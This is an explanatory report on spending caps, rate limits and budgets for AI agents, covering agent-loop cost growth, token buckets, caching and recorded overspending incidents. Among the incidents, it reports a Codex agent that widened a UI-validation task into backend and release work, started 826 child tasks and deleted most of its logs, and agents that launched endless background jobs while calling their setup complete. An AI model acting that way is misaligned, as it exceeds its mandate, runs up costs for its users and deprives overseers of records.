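# Budgets, Rate Limits and Resource Caps on AI Agents

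## What caps on agent activity limit, and how agent costs build up

A cap on an AI agent is a numerical limit on what the agent may spend or do, such as $5 per run or 20 emails per day. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, and the program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, then returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model ends it or something else stops it. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first model call to the last.

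Until recently most agents wrote code for professionals, but consumer agents now act through people's own accounts. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. They had previously required a $100 plan. Each Dot also gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). So for $20 a month, a person can run an agent that can send email and spend money, and that works faster than anyone can read along.

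### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

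Anthropic's guide to its agent software gives an example of a short run in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. On the first pass the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files, and on the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests. On the fourth it writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. Anthropic calls each pass a "turn", while Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from the user's message to the final answer, so a ten-turn limit would mean very different things under the two definitions. "Step" is a less ambiguous word for a single pass.

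Runaway bills happen because a run in this design ends only when the model responds without a tool call. Anthropic's guide warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long without limits, and it recommends setting a budget by default for agents in production.

### What a cap can count

The caps in this table are illustrations. The last column matters most when choosing between them, since every unit leaves something uncounted.

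| What the cap counts | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $5 a run | Any harmful act that costs little |
| Tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill model use) | 2 million a run | Charges for tools and machines |
| Steps | 50 a run | The size of each step |
| Time | 30 minutes a run | How much happens in parallel |
| API calls (requests to another program) | 60 a minute | What each call does |
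| Messages | 20 emails a day | The number of recipients on each |
| Machines | 2 at once | How large they are and how long they run |
| Records changed | 100 a run | Which records |

A token cap doesn't limit all of an agent's costs. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists web searches at $10 per thousand and hosted agent sessions at $0.08 per hour of running time, both on top of token charges.

A cap also needs a scope, which may be one action, one run, or a period such as a day. Anthropic's agent software lets developers cap both steps and dollars, but the two caps have different scopes. The dollar total accumulates across a conversation and includes spending by any subagents (further agents that the first one starts). The step count restarts each time the program moves on to a message the user has queued, so ten queued messages under a 50-step cap could produce 500 steps.

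Caps also differ in what happens when activity reaches them. A hard limit refuses or stops further activity, while a soft limit only triggers a warning or a change of behaviour. Anthropic's monthly spend caps are hard limits. An organisation that reaches its cap gets no more model calls until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets the caps at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the company's three standard customer tiers.

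A quota is an allowance that a platform or administrator grants to an account. OpenAI lists 40 messages a month for ChatGPT's agent mode on its Plus plan and 400 on Pro. Only the user's opening requests count, so the quota does not limit how many steps the agent takes after each one.

A rate limit caps activity per unit of time, but an agent can stay within it and still spend a lot. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent that uses the full rate limit can spend $4 a minute on input and another $4 on output. That is $480 an hour, which would use up the tier's $500 monthly allowance in 63 minutes. The hourly cost could be higher, because Anthropic bills for input read from a cache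 but doesn't count it toward the rate limit.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, a method network engineers have used for decades. The "tokens" here are permits, not units of text. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a bucket that fills with permits at a steady rate r, up to a capacity b. Each action removes one permit. If the bucket is empty, the system can delay the action, refuse it (a hard limit), or let it through but mark it (a soft limit).

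The bucket allows at most b + rT actions in any interval of length T. It holds at most b permits at the start of the interval, and the refill adds at most rT more during it. Every action uses a permit, and the bucket cannot go below zero.

Suppose an agent's email tool has a bucket with a capacity of 20 that refills at 10 an hour. The agent can send 20 emails in the first few seconds. It can send at most 100 over an eight-hour day (20 + 80) and 7,220 over thirty days.

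A limit advertised as "100 an hour" and built with a capacity of 100 allows 200 actions in its first hour, because the agent can use both the full bucket and the hour's refill. A smaller bucket brings the real maximum closer to the advertised one, and Anthropic notes that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second. As long as the refill rate r is above zero, the total number of actions has no ceiling, because the agent can keep acting as the bucket refills. Setting r to zero leaves a fixed budget equal to the capacity b, so an ordinary per-run budget is a special case of the token bucket.

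The burst needs its own limit if a person is to have time to react. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard for network traffic, combines the token bucket with a peak rate. For the email tool, a second bucket that holds one token and refills at one a minute would spread the opening burst of 20 emails over at least 19 minutes.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

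A model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to resend the instructions, the earlier tool calls and all their results at every step. Each step adds to this history, which raises the cost of every later step.

In an invented example where the history grows by 4,000 tokens a step, the first step reads 4,000 tokens, the second reads 8,000, and step n reads 4,000n. The total over n steps is 4,000 × n(n+1)/2 tokens.

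- 50 steps read 5.1 million input tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million, that costs $15.30.
- 100 steps read 20.2 million, which costs $60.60.

Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the total cost. The first step costs about a cent and the hundredth costs $1.20, so a cap of 100 steps is a poor guide to spending unless one knows how quickly the history grows.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each, in a setup that resent the full history at every step. The agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even though providers charge more for each output token. The models in the study are older than today's best, but the history is resent because of the agent loop, which would affect newer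 models in the same way.

**Prompt caching** lowers the cost of long runs. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text into a five-minute cache and, on most models, 0.1 times the input price to read it back. With caching, each step in the example writes 4,000 new tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it. Fifty steps then cost $2.22 and a hundred cost $7.44.

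That is a large saving, but doubling the steps still more than triples the cost. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear rather than quadratic in the length of the conversation. This describes the provider's computation, but the customer still pays for every cached token at every step, so the bill keeps a quadratic term with a smaller coefficient. At Anthropic's usual rates, the cumulative cost of cache reads in the example catches up with that of cache writes at step 26, or at step 101 on the models for which Anthropic charges 0.025 times the input price for reads. Bai and colleagues examined one model closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cache reads were the largest item in every phase of its work, in both dollars and tokens.

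The saving also depends on the cache working. Bolin lists changes that cause cache misses in Codex, such as switching models or changing the set of tools mid-conversation. Bolin also describes an early bug that caused misses because Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order. A tool call that outlasts the cache's five-minute lifetime could also cause a miss. At step 100 of the example, reading the old history from the cache costs 12 cents, while writing it to the cache again costs $1.49.

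**Compaction** replaces the history with a shorter version whenever it passes a threshold, so cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of quadratically. Suppose the program in the example replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary every 25 steps. Including the calls that write the summaries, the model then reads about 6.3 million tokens over 100 steps and about 12.9 million over 200, compared with 80.4 million over 200 steps without compaction.

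Compaction loses information, though. Anthropic warns that it may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation. A limit typed in the first message, such as "Spend no more than $40", could be lost this way.

Some suppliers also charge a higher rate per token for long prompts, which makes long histories even more expensive. OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates of *GPT-6 Astra* for prompts above 272,000 tokens. The uncompacted example exceeds that length at step 69, and steps 69 to 100 account for more than half of all the tokens read. Anthropic charges the same rate per token across the whole million-token window of its recent models, so the rate would not rise partway through the same run.

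### Quantity and severity

A cap limits how much an agent does but doesn't check whether any particular action is right. If a cap allows N actions and each could do up to h in harm, the total harm can reach N × h, and the cap controls only N.

A cap works well for harms that build up from small, similar pieces, such as model fees, unwanted emails or server load. Halving the allowance roughly halves the worst case. A cap works badly when a single action can do most of the damage, such as a command that deletes a customer database or an email that sends it to a stranger. At step 50 of the cached example, the delete command would cost about seven cents in input tokens. It would count as one step and one call, and it would pass every budget in the table except possibly the one on records changed.

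Caps limit harm better when they count something closer to the harm. A cap on deleted records, for example, tracks damage better than a cap on tokens, and a cap of zero is a ban. But a cap of 100 deletions doesn't distinguish the 100 most important records from any others. Distinguishing them requires a rule about the content of an action, or a person who approves it.

Payment systems for agents combine spending caps with restrictions on where agents can spend. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes tools that would let users of OpenAI's agents set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. A $50 cap on its own would let an agent pay $50 to a fraudulent shop. A list of permitted merchants could block that payment, but it would not stop the agent from ordering the same $50 item from a permitted shop every day for a month.

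## How agent runs overspend: the recorded cases

The recorded accidents range from $87 of failed requests to a company's entire AI budget for the year, and the quality of the evidence also varies widely. Uber has discussed its overrun in public, and the security firm Mandiant vouches for a $50,000 case at a company it doesn't name. But the most famous figure, $47,000 for a loop between agents, comes from a startup that was selling a remedy, and the weekly costs in its own account add up to little more than half that amount.

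Each cause of overspending calls for a different cap, so it helps to take the cases cause by cause.

### Repeating a failing step

The $50,000 case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). A financial-services provider had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (an empty field), its formatting tool failed, but the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid API calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the case for the trade site Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in detail.

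That is about $3.30 a call and 250 calls a minute. A cap of 50 calls would have stopped the agent after about 12 seconds and $170. A rate limit of 60 calls a minute, with no cap, would still have let it spend $12,000 in the hour.

A repeated-failure detector, which stops a run after, say, five failed attempts at the same thing, could have acted sooner than the 50-call cap. It also doesn't stop long runs that are making progress. The detector should count failures on the same record, because an agent that varies each attempt slightly will get past a detector that looks only for identical calls.

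Small versions of this failure are probably common. In *The Cost Circuit Breaker*, Chedal mentions a team that lost $87 to failed requests before it put all its retry logic in one place.

Other large figures for loops like this have no traceable origin. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* reports that a July 2025 loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. The wide range suggests an estimate, since a bill would show a single amount. Chedal also mentions a $30,000 loop, citing an unnamed Reddit user.

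### Agents prompting one another

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the case behind the $47,000 figure. The startup GetOnStack ran four agents to research market data. Two of them kept sending each other requests for help and clarification, and the loop ran for 11 days before anyone noticed.

The startup's API costs were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, when the team stopped the loop. These add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the well-known $47,000 total unexplained. The loop ran for eleven days, so it began in the third week and can account for at most $24,640, the combined cost of the third and fourth weeks.

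The story has also changed in the retelling. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the team learned of the problem from its monthly invoice. Chedal describes a single agent in a retry loop, but gives the same sum and the same 11 days. According to Anhaia, the story first appeared on Medium, and the site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. The many articles that repeat the figure probably all rely on one source, which ZenML warns is also a product pitch, so the sum isn't reliable even though the failure is plausible.

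GetOnStack then spent six weeks building message queues, monitoring and cost controls. These cost about $800 a month before any agent did any work, compared with about $550 a month ($127 a week) for the agents themselves at the start. A much simpler limit, such as a maximum of 20 messages between two agents on one task, would have caught the loop. Even a weekly budget of $1,000 would have stopped it in the third week, at a total cost of $2,018.

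A long loop can also be very cheap. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers set two agents replying to each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, which would have cost $2.40 at Claude Fable 5.2's price even if all of them were output tokens. The researchers later found that a user had stepped in every few messages to keep the agents writing, so this wasn't an endless loop. A time limit would have flagged the exchange long before a dollar limit, but the accounting agent spent its $50,000 in less time than many useful runs take.

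### Too many subagents, or machines that are too big

The one reported case of runaway subagents is poorly supported. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Codex agent started 826 child tasks from a single prompt on July 10, 2026. The user had asked it to validate a user interface, but the agent expanded the job to include backend infrastructure, login systems and release work. It used an estimated $78,000 in tokens before anyone noticed, and it deleted most of its logs. The account had no spending cap or alerts.

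A concurrency limit, which caps how many subagents may run at once, only slows this kind of failure down. With ten subagents at a time, all 826 tasks would still have run, at an average of $94 each. If each task took half an hour, the work would have lasted about 41 hours, giving someone a chance to notice it. A limit on the total number of subagents also bounds the cost. Twenty tasks at the same average would have cost about $1,900. A dollar budget for the run would also have worked if it counted the subagents' spending.

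Agents can also overspend on rented computers. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan a hobbyists' computer network in May 2026. The agent started five machines on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, each with 48 virtual processors. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours. The operator asked the community for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

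A token cap would not have prevented this, because the agent needed only a few short commands to start five machines. The operator needed to limit the size of the machines as well as their number, because even one that large was far more than the job required.

Both stories should count as unconfirmed because they come from Auton AI News, a small site, and not from the companies involved or an established outlet.

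### Agents left running

In August 2026, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, told Fortune that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. He found out while at dinner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). The sum is small, but the case is better supported than most of the larger ones because a named executive confirmed it.

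*The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that Jenkins had given a prepaid wallet, which would normally work as a hard limit. But the wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero. In token-bucket terms, it had a capacity of $1,000 and an instant refill, so it did not limit total spending. Turning off the automatic refill would have capped the loss. Jenkins seems not to have minded much, and thinks the efficiency is worth an occasional surprise of this size. That is a reasonable view of a $1,000 loss, but the same setup would also have allowed a $20,000 loss.

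Agents can also start processes that keep running after the agents themselves have stopped. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent given a monitoring task wrote two background scripts that repeated forever, then announced that the setup was complete. In another, an agent created a cron job (a command that a computer repeats on a schedule) with no end date. The researchers were trying to make the agents waste resources, so these tests don't show how often agents do this by accident.

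These cases show why a per-run cap can miss spending that continues after a run ends, since the run's budget ends with it. Suppose a scheduled job starts a new agent run every hour and each run costs 50 cents. Every run would stay well under a $5 cap, but the job would cost $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. If the schedule expired after a week unless someone renewed it, a forgotten job would cost at most $84.

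### Heavy use that nobody budgeted for

The best-documented overrun, at Uber, involved no malfunction. In April 2026 the company's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year, largely on coding tools such as Claude Code. If the money lasted four months, Uber was spending at about three times the planned rate.

Uber had encouraged heavy use of AI tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, describes internal leaderboards that ranked software engineers by how much they used them. The budget was also out of date. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set it in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. A step limit or a loop detector would not have flagged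 most of these runs, because the overrun came from their combined cost.

Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison quotes. An engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the US. A weakness of this cap is that anyone who adopts another tool gets another $1,500 a month.

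By August, Uber seems to have changed its approach. In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, Uber engineer Medisetty (2026) describes a single spending tier shared across all of an engineer's interactive tools, with separate tiers for automated agents. Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager has to approve a move to a higher tier. A counter in the engineer's terminal shows the running cost. Medisetty presents these measures as a way to avoid strict caps.

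Uber also made the work itself cheaper:

- Subagents use a weaker and less expensive model by default.
- Interactive sessions compact their history at 400,000 tokens. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) calls this a cap on sessions, but the session continues after compaction.
- Scripts handle database queries, so that the raw results no longer pass through the model. In one test, a query that returned 50 rows from a wide table used 1,431,594 tokens the old way and 900 the new way.
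- The prompt cache for interactive sessions now lasts an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than that. A sample dashboard in the post shows $4,162 of spending, of which $1,098 went on cache misses.

With the model held fixed, Uber's cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, and its cost per session by 52%. Weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and August. Total spending has levelled off since April but has not returned to the original budget. Uber introduced the spending tiers and the engineering changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

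Other large employers have made similar changes. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta and AT&T were capping staff use of AI and that Amazon had scrapped its own usage leaderboard. Apple reduced its existing cap in November, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026).

A very large bill can also be deliberate. Tokita, in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, used $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI's services in one month in 2026, with 100 Codex agents running at once. They made 7.6 million requests at an average of about 17 cents each. The account comes from a personal blog, and the heavy use it describes seems planned. Someone could have predicted the bill fairly well from the number of agents and their hourly cost, which works out to about $18 per agent if they ran around the clock.

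On flat-rate subscriptions, the supplier can overspend instead of the customer. Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each. Quotas on these plans mainly protect the supplier, and a subscriber can't rely on them to prevent waste. Large companies such as Uber can no longer buy these plans, so they pay for all the tokens their employees use.

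### Which cap stops which failure

The settings in this table are illustrations. The evidence is for the best-supported case of each cause.

| Cause | Evidence | Cap that would have stopped it soonest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failing step | $50,000 in under an hour; a security firm's report, company unnamed | Repeated-failure detector (stop after 5 failures on one record), with a step limit behind it |
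| Agents prompting one another | 11-day loop; a startup's own account, with a doubtful total | Message limit (20 between two agents on one task) |
| Too many subagents | 826 tasks and an estimated $78,000; unconfirmed | Limit on total subagents (20 a run), plus a concurrency limit to slow them down |
| Oversized machines | $6,531 in 24 hours; unconfirmed | Limit on the size and number of machines (one small server) |
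| An agent left running | $1,000 in a weekend; confirmed by a named executive | Prepaid balance with no automatic refill |
| A forgotten schedule | Researchers' tests only; no recorded bill | Expiry date (one week unless renewed) |
| Heavy use that nobody budgeted for | A year's budget gone in about four months; confirmed by Uber | Monthly budget for each person or team, shared across all tools |

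## Why a budget alert is not a cap: lessons from cloud bills

The large cloud services let customers set monthly budgets, but these have usually only triggered an email after the money has been spent. This matters for agents because they rent the same machines and model providers bill in a similar way.

A budget alert does not cap spending, as a student using Google's Vertex AI service learned. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* describes how the student fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on the couple's chat history as a birthday present. The student expected to pay $150 to $200 and set a budget alert at £5. The job ran for about four hours overnight and cost £11,550. At that average rate, it passed £5 in about six seconds.

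### Metering delay

Cloud providers don't know what a customer is spending as it happens. Each service counts usage in its own units, such as requests or gigabytes. A billing system later converts the counts into money, applies any discounts and adds everything up. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours.

The metering delay is the time between an expense and the moment the limiting system registers it. Shortening it costs money. The data company Snowflake began letting customers cut the delay on their budgets to one hour in September 2025, but warns in *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) that this increases the budget's own computing costs.

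A simple formula gives the approximate damage:

overspend ≈ burn rate × (metering delay + response time)

The overspend is the burn rate, or spending per hour, multiplied by the sum of the metering delay and the response time. The response time runs from when the system learns of the problem until the spending stops. At $200 an hour, a ten-hour metering delay costs $2,000 and a ten-minute delay costs about $33, if the spending then stops at once. If the ten-minute system only emails a customer who is asleep for the next eight hours, the overspend is about $1,633, and $1,600 of that comes from the slow response.

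AWS's own alarms did not stop a billing fault in July 2026. A configuration change corrupted the data that AWS uses to convert usage into charges, and customers began to see absurd cost estimates. One customer with $0.19 in charges saw an estimate of $2.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*). The alarms detected the fault within eight minutes, according to Heaton (2026, *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it*), but they neither halted the process nor alerted the engineers, who started investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained. The wrong estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours. Amazon told Shanklin (2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*) that they did not affect what anyone owed.

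### Where large bills have come from

The startup Milkie Way ran up a $72,000 bill in March 2020 while testing a new service, as its founder, Sudeep Chauhan, recounts in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*. The software ran on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs code on demand, and kept its data in Firebase, a Google database. Chauhan had set a budget of $7 and assumed that the project could not spend more, according to BestHub. The team had chosen Cloud Run over Google's Cloud Functions because Cloud Functions stopped any job after nine minutes, a limit that might have contained the damage. The first emails reached Chauhan the next day. The company came close to bankruptcy but survived.

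Other people's software can also run up a bill. In 2024 the engineer Maciej Pocwierz created a private storage bucket on Amazon's S3 service for a client's prototype and uploaded a few test files. Two days later the bill was over $1,300, as Pocwierz writes in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*. The bucket happened to have the same name as a placeholder in a widely used program, so copies of that program were trying to write to it. They sent nearly 100 million requests in one day. S3 refused them, but Willison (2024) notes that AWS charged the same $5 per million for refused requests as for accepted ones. That comes to about $500 for the day, so the bill must have included other days or other charges. AWS refunded it as an exception, and Jeff Barr of AWS agreed with the criticism of the policy. No limit on Pocwierz's own software would have helped, since it didn't send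 the requests.

In 2024, the web host Netlify billed a customer on its free plan $104,500. The customer's site had used 190 terabytes of bandwidth in four days, according to the post that *Bye, bye, Netlify* quotes. In *I am the OP of that $104K bill post*, the customer describes repeated requests for a single audio file. Netlify first suspected an attack but later doubted it, according to a news report quoted by the forum user Aatube. Netlify also said it had notified the customer several times as the traffic grew and got no response. Its support team reduced the bill to about $5,000. After the story spread online, the chief executive waived the whole bill, according to *Netlify billing horror story*.

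Some bills build up slowly. In *Google Cloud Run cost me $4,676 in 6 weeks with zero traff*, a solo developer describes changing a Cloud Run setting after consulting Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The developer expected to save money, but costs rose by about 1,800% on services that were mostly idle, which the developer discovered when a credit card failed at a coffee shop.

The table applies the formula to each bill's average burn rate, assuming that something stops the spending as soon as the meter catches up. Peak rates were probably higher.

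| Bill | Average rate | Overspend with a 24-hour delay | Overspend with a 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkie Way (taking the two hours literally) | $36,000 an hour | $72,000 (all of it) | $6,000 |
| The student's fine-tuning job | £2,890 an hour | £11,550 (all of it) | £480 |
| Netlify customer | $1,090 an hour | $26,100 | $180 |
| S3 bucket | $27 an hour | $650 | $4.50 |
| Idle Cloud Run services | $4.60 an hour | $111 | $0.80 |

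A daily alert would have been enough for the idle services, if the developer had read it. It would have been useless for Milkie Way and the student, whose jobs finished in a few hours. Even ten minutes is expensive at Milkie Way's rate, and the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour would have spent at least $8,300 in that time. When spending is that fast, the limit has to be enforced before each call rather than after the charges appear on the bill.

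### What cloud budgets do today

Google and Amazon introduced controls in 2026 that stop spending, while Microsoft's Azure budgets still only send alerts unless the customer builds something more. These details come from the companies' documentation, except for the update interval of AWS Budgets.

| Control | How late it acts | What it stops | What the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure budget | Cost data in 8–24 hours, a check every 24 hours, then an email within about an hour | Nothing by default | Nothing by default |
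| AWS Budgets | Data updates up to three times a day | Nothing by default | Depends on the action the customer adds |
| AWS spend limit (limited release) | No stated delay | A whole project | All project data, after 90 days without action |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Within minutes for AI services | New use of one service in one project | No stored data |

The three delays described in Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets add up to 49 hours in the worst case, or $9,800 of spending at $200 an hour. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* explains how customers can automatically stop all the virtual machines in a group when spending reaches the budget, but the shutdown would rely on the same delayed spending figures.

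AWS Budgets can also trigger actions that block the creation of new resources or stop chosen machines, either automatically or after a person approves, according to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*. But AWS warns that Auto Scaling, which adjusts the number of machines to demand, will restart a stopped machine or launch a replacement unless a second budget action prevents it. W3Schools' *AWS Budgets* and Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* both put the update frequency at three times a day. Convective's title, from December 4, 2026, doesn't reflect the new spend limit, but it's still accurate for customers without access to it.

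That spend limit is a real cap, because AWS stops all of a project's resources when the project reaches it. The minimum limit is $20 or AWS's estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is higher, so a customer already running expensive machines has to stop them before setting a low limit.

AWS also offers optional controls that act earlier and can be more destructive than the limit. About four days before a project would reach its limit, one of them "pauses" the most expensive active resources. AWS pauses a rented machine by terminating it and keeping a copy of its disks. It pauses a customer's fine-tuned model on reserved capacity by deleting the model's weights, so the customer has to train it again. These controls also depend on days of warning, which AWS doesn't get when an agent uses up a month's allowance in an hour.

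Before Google offered spend caps, many companies built their own shut-offs out of "destructive actions" such as removing the payment method from an account, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Spend Caps*. Google's caps leave stored data alone. Google released a public preview in July 2026, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reported the full release in November. To act faster, Google enforces the caps on estimated costs at list prices, so a customer with discounts or credits may hit a cap before owing that much. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services trigger within minutes.

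The caps have large gaps, though. They cover only the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. One of these caps could have paused Milkie Way's code, but couldn't have directly covered Milkie Way's Firebase database. Rented machines and storage also keep running and costing money, so an agent could still rent oversized machines, as one reportedly did on AWS in May. And if a customer lifts a cap by hand to get a service working again without also raising the amount, the cap won't trigger again that month, which could leave a runaway agent with no cap.

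The two companies also seem to differ on who pays for overspending caused by the metering delay. Google bills it as usual. AWS describes its spend limit as "the most you'll pay per month for a project" and refers to "usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS absorbs the excess. According to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026), a machine-written summary of the contract, AWS may restrict the use of spend limits by customers who repeatedly exceed them, which fits this reading. If so, AWS's arrangement is better, because only the provider can shorten the delay, and absorbing the excess gives it a reason to do so.

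### Caps at the model providers

OpenAI has removed its hard caps once and brought them back. When it introduced monthly project limits in 2024, its settings page said that requests above the limit would be rejected, and Willison welcomed this as protection against "accidental bankruptcy". Later wording, quoted in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, described the same budget as a soft threshold that did not interrupt requests. In *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, ea016 complained that customers could no longer cap the spending on a leaked key. Hard caps returned on July 22, 2026, according to the software company Torii. Anyone who relies on a provider's cap should check periodically that it still blocks requests.

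OpenAI's current caps can apply to one project or a whole organisation. Customers have to switch on hard enforcement; otherwise the monthly figure only produces alerts. Once spending reaches a hard limit, requests return an error. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement isn't instant and that spending can slightly exceed the limit, but gives no figure for the delay.

Google added project spending caps for its Gemini models in March 2026, seven months after a billing error had left some developers with charges above $70,000 for services they never used, as PPC Land (2026) reports. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes and that customers are responsible for what they spend during it. One customer, in *Feature Request*, called this an unacceptable risk and argued that ten minutes could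 produce thousands of dollars in charges. Overspending by $2,000 in ten minutes would require spending at a rate of $12,000 an hour, which is far beyond a single ordinary agent but possible for a large group of agents or a thief with a stolen key.

Customers can set the cap below the amount they are willing to spend. VibeCodeHQ's *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps* suggests a cap of $90 for a true budget of $100. By the formula, that $10 of headroom covers ten minutes of spending at up to $60 an hour. An agent that spends $480 an hour would need $80 of headroom, and so a cap of $20. A rate limit helps because it limits the burn rate and therefore the headroom needed. VibeCodeHQ also warns that large batch jobs can exceed a cap before Google enforces it.

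Users have reported both spending past a cap and being blocked below one. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer with a €600 limit says usage reached €1,006.55 at the end of May 2026. Overspending by that much in ten minutes would require spending about €2,400 an hour, so either the spending came in a very fast burst or the cap took much longer than ten minutes to act. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) describes Google blocking a project for about 15 hours when usage showed as ¥9,089. These are unverified forum posts, and they don't show how common either failure is.

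Anthropic also lets customers set monthly limits on top of the hard caps that come with its customer tiers, according to VibeCodeHQ. On December 1, 2026, AWS announced limits for Bedrock, its service for using models from several companies. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that administrators will be able to set a dollar limit for each user, group or role, and that requests above the limit will be blocked before they reach a model. The feature is in restricted preview.

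Each of these caps covers only what its provider bills. An agent that uses models from OpenAI and Google and rents machines from AWS needs at least three caps, and the most it can spend is the sum of the three caps plus the overspend on each.

### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services which charge by usage should cut customers off at a set amount unless they opt out. Coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and an email alert sent at midnight does not help someone who is asleep. Willison proposes a prominent checkbox for customers who want to remove the cap and accept the charges.

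Providers argue that stopping a live service can cost more than the bill. An online shop that goes offline on its busiest day loses sales, and the sudden rise in traffic may have used up the budget. AWS calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience". Restarting can also be hard. In *Account suspended*, an AWS customer says a website had been down since March 14, 2026, because free credits had run out and the payment link led back to the same error. Some customers would rather pay. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, objected to the spending caps that Google imposed in April 2026 and asked why Google couldn't just charge for the usage.

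Netlify chose to keep sites running and forgive mistaken bills afterwards. In a reply reposted by a forum user called A Mouse, its chief executive said the company had forgiven many bills over nine years without any publicity. But the support team's first offer in the $104,500 case left the customer owing about $5,000. Customers can't plan around forgiveness that depends on which support agent handles their case.

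A cap doesn't require deleting stored data, which would be much worse than a few hours offline. Google's caps pause new requests and leave the data where it is. Storage charges continue, but they usually grow slowly enough for an alert to work.

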